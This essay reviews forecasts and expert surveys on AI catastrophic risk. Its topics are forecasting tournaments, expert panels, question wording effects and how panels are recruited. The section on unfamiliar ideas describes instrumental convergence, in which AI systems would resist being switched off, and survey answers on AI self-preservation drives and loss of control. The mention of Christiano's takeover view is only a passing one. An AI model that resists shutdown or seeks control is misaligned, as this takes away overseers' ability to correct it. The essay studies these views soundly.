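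Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged written reasons and revised their answers. The organisers paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to score the longest forecasts, so they also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and those who came closest were rewarded.

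| Forecast for 2100, made in 2022 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

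Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument, despite the incentives. They suggested that participants might have been looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since the right answers would not be known for decades. In support, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

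Some participants blamed the tournament itself for the lack of agreement between the groups. In comments on the institute's announcement, one wrote that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complex subject and had wanted to arrange calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A slower conversation about fewer questions might have done more to bring the groups together.

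Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, did not settle the matter either. Those who scored highest gave lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters scored higher than experts. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

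A smaller follow-up in 2023 with people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it suggested that part of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

### How both groups did on AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability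 of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over the four questions, experts gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

This counts in the experts' favour, but less than four independent successes would. All four results followed from the rapid improvement of language models, so how well someone did on the whole set would have depended on whether they foresaw that improvement.

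Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

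The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would indicate whose long-run risk estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between the two. Neither the superforecasters' record in geopolitics nor the experts' greater accuracy on benchmarks is therefore more than a weak reason to prefer that group's estimate, which was 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk depended largely on their expectation that AI would develop slowly, so by their own reasoning, faster progress should still have raised those estimates. During the tournament, those who later answered a follow-up survey had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070.

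### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly every month. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy when the institute announced it in November 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether they change their minds, which surveying a new group each year cannot do.

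The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

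Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do on some measures. Their median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, against 2030 for experts. Among those assuming that AI will outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both groups may again be underestimating the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, but before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

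The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm. To separate views on risk from views on speed, it described scenarios with slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, again defined as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years.

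| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the unconditional chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both figures lie between those for the slow and rapid scenarios, as they should. This suggests that the experts' estimates are consistent, though they could still be wrong.

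Much of the gap between the 0.3% and the estimates in the 2025 Delphi study comes from differing definitions. The Delphi panel gave several risks a chance of catastrophe above 15% over about the same period, but the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The forecasting panel also answered a question about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%. This is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly and 50 deaths is a low threshold, but it suggests that the two groups may disagree much less than their headline figures imply.

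Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did, while members of the public gave it 35%. So the 2022 pattern, in which experts were more worried than superforecasters, does not hold for every kind of harm.

### Elicited numbers in risk models

Some researchers split the question of how likely a disaster is into parts that experts know more about. In a July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters how particular AI abilities would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Experts thought some of these abilities would multiply the risk by two to five. One was matching a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most of the experts did not expect until after 2030. Testing showed that a model could already do this. Conditional estimates like these stay useful even when the forecast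 of the condition is wrong, because readers can use the estimate that matches what happened.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led from the non-profit SaferAI, built whole models from expert estimates. The nine models estimate how much AI adds to the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the approach on a single factor. One of the nine models, for example, covers ransomware attacks against small companies by moderately skilled criminals.

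The researchers first wrote the expected yearly loss as a product:

number of criminal groups × attacks per group per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The model divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives, such as getting into a network and taking control of more accounts. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model calculates its chance of success by multiplying together the probability of each step, given that the previous step worked.

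Next, the researchers estimated every factor for a baseline scenario in which criminals gain nothing from AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and had a cybersecurity expert review the result. This baseline is also uncertain, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

The researchers then used two benchmarks to link what AI can do to what criminals achieve with it. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each task, experts imagined an AI system that could solve it and everything easier, then estimated the factor again.

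The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, the full model would have required each expert to give 50 four-part answers, all with reasons. To reduce this work, the team left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led their discussion in an online workshop.

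Finally, the team fitted probability curves to each expert's answers and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values. The results together formed a distribution of possible yearly losses.

Small changes in the inputs compound in a model like this, and so do errors in estimating them. If AI raised the number of groups by 20%, attacks per group by 20%, the chance of success by 40% and the damage by 10%, expected losses would more than double.

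Picking one expert per run also amounts to taking the panel's mean, which is sensitive to high answers, as described above. In the ransomware model, the average loss was above the 75th percentile of the simulated losses because a minority of very large values pulled it up. Experts disagreed most about the factors with no upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another apparently ignored the baseline and gave an answer three times lower.

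Events have not confirmed any of the model's estimates of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's also reported wide ranges, as they arguably should. Some did and some hardly did, but even if all of them had, this would only show consistency with the group. The model also assumes that criminals can get around any safeguards and that defenders do not improve. It is of little use for estimating the rarest disasters, because experts find it hard to judge how extreme losses affect an average. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and see the model's main benefit as letting critics identify which number they dispute. The published detail serves this modest aim, since someone who thinks the total is too high can find out whether the problem is the number of criminals or the damage per attack.

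### Language models as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues had nine human experts, which was enough for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, they simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and having it answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Both people and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of criminal groups were up to 70% lower. When these figures were multiplied together, the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

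Nobody knows whether the humans' or the simulated answers were closer to the truth, but the simulated ones had some defects. They sometimes implied that an AI system able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less. They also varied less than the humans' answers, perhaps because they all came from one language model given five different descriptions.

These defects affected the results. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent reduction probably arose because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses from the calculation and lowered the average.

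Researchers are keen to simulate experts with language models, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it promising that simulated estimates can correlate highly with human ones. But correlation is too weak a test. If every simulated estimate were exactly a tenth of the human one, the correlation would be perfect and the predicted losses would be 90% lower. The errors also don't always go in the same direction. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of language models, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios were biased upwards.

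Murray and colleagues found that a second round did not noticeably improve the simulated estimates, so they used only one. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three language models forecast 202 questions with known outcomes, read one another's reasons and forecast again. Groups of different models that shared the same information improved by about 4%, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve. This may explain Murray and colleagues' result, and it is a reason to build simulated panels from several different models.

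On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that one well-known comparison used human forecasts from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. That objection does not apply to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same questions in the same season. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier, and the remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

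In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk by a group of leading AI models. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test. Conditional forecasts are hard to test, whether people or AI models make them, because if AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed rapid progress.

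## How question wording changes expert answers

The probability an expert gives also depends on how the researcher words the question. Differences in wording largely explain why two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster.

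Grace's team, most of whom worked at the Californian research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The other team, at University College London, surveyed people with AI papers on a preprint site in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

### Naming a worry and giving a probability

Both results can be true because the respondents had different tasks. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. When the London team asks "What one thing most worries you about AI?", she may well write "fake videos", because they already exist. If every researcher thought this way, Grace and colleagues would report 100% and O'Donovan and colleagues would report 0%.

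The 2023 survey contains evidence that many researchers do think this way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Although the survey is known for its extinction figures, these respondents ranked false information, such as deepfakes, first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether people rated a scenario as concerning because they thought it was likely, disastrous, or both.

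The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers take extinction seriously. The survey supports the narrower claim that few researchers put this threat first, but the London team's Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its headline with "Our survey suggests not".

Even that small number depends on how the team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues assigned each of 3,718 written replies to up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" received 3.4% of replies, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. A reply about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests went under alignment, and one about the eventual disempowerment of humans went under disempowerment. Together, the four categories cover between 4%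 and 10.4% of replies, depending on how many replies were in more than one.

The largest category, malicious use, had 10.6%. Merging the four related categories could put fears about advanced AI close to the top, and splitting malicious use into crime, war and propaganda could push it down the list. Still, no reasonable merging would make existential risk the main worry of most researchers. The paper does not report how often two people sorting the same reply agreed.

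### Open and closed questions

The London survey also used both an open question and a closed one. When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When they answered in their own words, 8.8% mentioned misinformation, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% training data, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud.

Part of the difference arises because people could tick several harms but had to name one main worry. The list also reminds people of harms, since a respondent may sincerely consider cybercrime a serious problem but not think of it when given an empty text box.

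An open question can reveal worries that the researchers didn't think to list. About 5% of the London respondents were most worried about hype, which was not among the 11 scenarios in the 2023 survey. Others objected to companies developing AI mainly for profit. Grace and colleagues let their respondents add a scenario, but only 115 did.

The disadvantage of an open question is that it is hard to interpret what respondents leave out. Only 0.1% of replies in the London survey concerned the lack of public involvement in AI governance, but researchers who named something else may also have thought the public had too little say.

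### Four versions of the extinction question

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, then asked each one of them one of three more direct questions about extinction.

| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that such AI, assuming someone builds it, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as one of five outcomes adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 38% |
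| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 51% |
| A close variant of the question about AI advances | 655 | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, which includes it. Yet more people gave the narrower event at least a 10% chance. The gap of four percentage points could be luck, since samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten. It would also fit people's well-known tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it.

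The difference between the general question and the direct ones is harder to attribute to chance, because the same people answered both. About 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the three direct versions combined, compared with 38% on the general question. Roughly one respondent in twelve must therefore have answered on different sides of 10% within the same short survey. They may have had a reason to answer differently, such as the possibility of a disaster caused by less capable AI, but more likely their estimates were not firm.

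Many people also answer in round numbers, so a cut-off at exactly 10% makes small shifts look large. A respondent who moves from 9% to 10% is newly counted as worried. The medians were steadier, at 5% or 10% in every version of the question.

People without expertise can be swayed far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody gave them the same test.

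### The charge that the questions inflate concern

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions included no explanation of how AI would kill everyone. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks.

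Only the general question included the assumption Dietterich complained about, and that question produced the lowest share of worried answers, so the results do not support the complaint. The question about loss of control named a mechanism and produced the highest share, although van Erven might have expected naming a mechanism to make people less worried.

Fewer researchers gave a high probability when extinction was one example within one of five outcomes than when the question was only about extinction. Drawing attention to extinction therefore probably raises the estimates somewhat. But the five-outcome question also mentioned extinction, so the survey did not measure what researchers would have said without any prompt.

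Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether AI researchers believe in an existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. Her defence of asking the question is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's other point, that most respondents probably did no careful risk analysis and did not have to justify their numbers. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the survey.

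O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking experts for predictions "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers" and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The criticism about uncertainty seems unfair to the 2023 survey, which had respondents spread their probabilities over five outcomes. 64% gave some chance to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad one. A question about a person's main worry cannot show that they consider both outcomes possible. The paper also charts 800 individual answers, which range from near certainty of a good outcome to near certainty of a disastrous one.

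The London team's argument about other ways of thinking is more convincing. A researcher who objects to a few companies controlling AI can't express that objection as a probability of extinction. Newspapers that report only "a 5% chance" also leave out the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues collected.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2023 survey, wording had its largest effect on predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

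An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of full automation only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possible cause is the preceding questions. Before considering all occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about why a machine couldn't be a midwife is likely to give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. It is not clear whose answer is better,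 because the first person has thought about real obstacles but has also been steered toward the hardest case.

The method of averaging may widen the gap. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. They entered "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents thought some job would never be automatable, the average could reach 50% only once the other four-fifths averaged 62.5%. A question that prompts people to look for exceptions might produce more "never" answers.

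The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years for each, while the other half saw numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. Respondents who estimated probabilities predicted a wait twice as long for machines that outperform people at every task.

| How the researchers obtained the estimate in 2023 | Years until an even chance, or until human level |
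|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply the years | 17 |
| Respondents say how far their own field has come, and the researchers extend the trend | 19 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 24 |
| Every task, respondents supply the probabilities | 34 |
| Every occupation, both formats combined | 93 |

A government planning its pension system would make very different decisions for 2047 and for 2116. If respondents had a settled belief about when machines will surpass people, their answers should not shift by decades when "tasks" is replaced with "occupations". The dates are better read as answers to particular questions than as forecasts of an event. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, writing that such framing effects suggest that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide, but they still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

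Repeating the same wording can at least show whether opinion has changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, so respondents expected faster progress. But the trend can also depend on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later.

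### What has happened to the dates since

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They thought AI would not have an even chance of solving such a problem until the 2040s or later. But AI has since improved at mathematics faster than forecasters expected, as its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed.

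AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, mentions a further round of the survey in 2024 whose results were still to come. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides newer dates. Its median of 2050 for non-physical work alone, described above, is later than the 2047 date for every task. Because the panel asked different people a different question, the comparison cannot show that experts became more cautious while AI progress was speeding up.

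Experts can still be wrong when a question is worded precisely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems. Later sets may be harder, but the institute thinks the experts substantially underestimated progress.

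Readers can also misunderstand what a number measures. The institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress by 2030. In 2025, it reported their average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario without thinking it had a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

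Individual forecasters have changed their predictions faster than survey results have changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several who revised their forecast dates in response to a METR report on AI research and development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. These are prominent people selected by one commentator, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical researcher expects.

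### People who did not answer

Wording can also affect who answers, as Dietterich's refusal shows. Grace and colleagues received replies from 15% of the people they reached, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That share would be about 6% of those invited if every non-respondent would have given a lower chance, and about 91% if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on respondents resembling non-respondents.

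Grace and colleagues paid participants $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to choose to take part because of their views on extinction. However, the invitation emails contained links to earlier surveys, which recipients could have followed.

They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that junior people were more likely to reply. However, seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, so more replies from senior people might not have changed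 the result much.

Campaigners do not seem to have answered the survey in large numbers either. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

These checks cannot rule out a difference of opinion between people with similar careers. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions, perhaps because they disliked what they saw. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the share of people giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 32%, so this group alone could not overturn the finding.

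The London survey is more exposed to the same problem. Its response rate was 7.6%, it offered no payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents. They acknowledge that respondents to such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Opinions about an unfamiliar idea

Some experts may never have considered the idea behind a question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested 111 AI experts on concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

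According to the paper's summary, only 21% "had heard of" the concept. But in the detailed results, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. At least one respondent in seven must have agreed without knowing anything about instrumental convergence. They may have reasoned their way to a similar view, remembered the idea from a film, or simply tended to agree with statements. The 51% therefore measures how plausible the statement sounded, not how many experts had examined the theory and accepted it. The statement also differs from the theory, which holds that an AI system would protect itself as a means to its goals, so an expert who knows the theory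 well might disagree that such drives emerge spontaneously.

One remedy is to explain an argument before asking about it. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. After reading the summary, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A shared summary at least ensures that respondents react to the same argument, although different wording might have changed the result.

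Field suggests that some experts dismiss AI risk because they do not know the research. Experts who knew the safety concepts were less likely to think that people can always just turn AI off. One of these concepts, scalable oversight, concerns how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them. Concern about AI could also be the cause of familiarity rather than the result, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

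Field's own experiment is a weak test of whether ignorance is the main reason for respondents' doubts. Respondents rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main reason, the warnings might have had more effect, but a few minutes' reading is no substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this stage.

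The same survey shows how easily a headline can depend on the choice of statement. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern, but a campaigner on either side could quote only one of the figures.

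Questions about how fast AI should advance have the same weakness. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower, while 39% chose somewhat or much faster. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, and 49% chose "eventually, but not soon" or "never". The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But someone content with today's pace could choose "current speed" in the first survey and "eventually, but not soon" in the second, and only the second answer would look like support for slowing AI development.

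## Who is counted as an expert

The answers to a survey depend partly on who receives it. Nobody licenses experts on AI risk, so each research team decides who qualifies. Researchers can only invite experts they have some way of reaching, and this can easily influence whom they count as an expert.

### Four ways onto a panel

For the 2023 survey of company practices, Schuett and colleagues built a purposive sample by choosing sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation. They then added some individuals from outside these organisations. They considered publications and job roles, as well as availability and willingness to take part. A team that knows its field can assemble a strong panel this way, but it will miss people whose work it has never come across. It can't estimate how many it has missed, because no complete list of experts exists.

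Other teams ask panellists to recommend further panellists, a method called snowball referral. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found 10 of their 25 interviewees through referrals and professional contacts. They asked for people who might disagree with the person recommending them, which should reduce the tendency to suggest friends, though interviewees can only name critics they have heard of. The other 15 came from workshops and literature searches. One search term was "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace. That search could find critics who had written about the idea, but not people who thought it too far-fetched to write about.

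Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, also recruited through professional networks and referrals, for a survey of 111 American national security practitioners. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. More than 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the panel represents officials who work on AI better than it represents national security officials in general. Inviting more people from the same networks reproduces the bias, although the report's foreword presents the sample size as a guard against it. According to the more careful methods section, the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue.

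For their Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database, asked them to nominate colleagues and approached others through professional networks. They also published a form on which anyone could nominate themselves. Self-nomination can reach people the team doesn't know. More than thirty of the paper's co-authors, many of whom were panellists, describe themselves as "independent" and name no employer or university. But people who volunteer for a study of AI risks probably worry about these risks more than their peers do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

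Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. This rule keeps the team's friendships from influencing who is invited. It also produces a full list of possible invitees, called a sampling frame, which lets the team compare those who answered with those who did not. The rule misses company researchers whose employers keep their work secret, as well as people who audit, regulate or operate AI systems but don't write conference papers. It also brings in many people who know machine learning well but have rarely thought about its risks.

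| Panel | How people got in | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-practice survey, 2023 | The researchers chose them | 92 | 51 (55%) |
| National security survey, 2026 | Professional networks and referrals | 350 | 111 (32%) |
| Delphi study of AI risks, 2025 | Email and referrals | 826 | 163 (20%) |
| Delphi study of AI risks, 2025 | Public form and professional networks | Unknown | About 109 |
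| Interviews on automated AI research, 2025 | Literature, workshops, contacts and referrals | 182 | 25 (14%) |

A high response rate does not make a good panel, since a team might get replies from everyone it invited by inviting only friends. Schuett and colleagues had the highest of these rates, perhaps because many of the people they invited knew them.

### The 2023 and 2026 panels

Schuett and colleagues wrote that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and the published names support this. Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to be named. Eleven of those worked at Google DeepMind, two at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where all seven of the study's researchers also worked. Every university and think tank on the list is in the United States, Britain or Canada. The 18 anonymous respondents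 may have been more varied.

The researchers also listed fields they largely left out, including safety engineering, organisation studies, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This gap may help explain why a quarter of the respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about managing risks across a whole organisation. Such industries have done this for decades, and their risk managers could have explained what it involves and whether it works.

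Schuett and colleagues considered their sample authoritative because the 92 people they invited included many of the leading experts in a small field. This reasoning is partly circular, because if leading experts are the people others in the field recognise, a team from the field will naturally have invited many of them.

To join the panel in the 2026 Delphi paper, people needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university posts focused on AI governance or risk. Panellists reported their own qualifications in screening questions. Most of them (228 of 272) met both requirements, while 41 qualified only through their jobs and three only through their research.

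Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 whose region the researchers report were from Europe or North America. The share for the whole panel could be anywhere from 61% to 84%. Two panellists came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, regions that together have about a quarter of the world's population. Men made up 68% of the panel and women 26%. Nine panellists worked at leading AI companies, or 4% of those with a known employer, compared with about half of the 2023 panel.

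It is harder to tell whether a more balanced panel would have answered differently. In the 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women, but a sample of 51 can reveal only large ones. The Delphi panel had 71 women, enough for a better check, and its data are public. The same check is impossible for Africa, because two people cannot show how African experts differ from others, even on questions where location should matter, such as how badly voice-cloning fraud would affect a country where most people bank by phone.

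### Credentials, track records and practice

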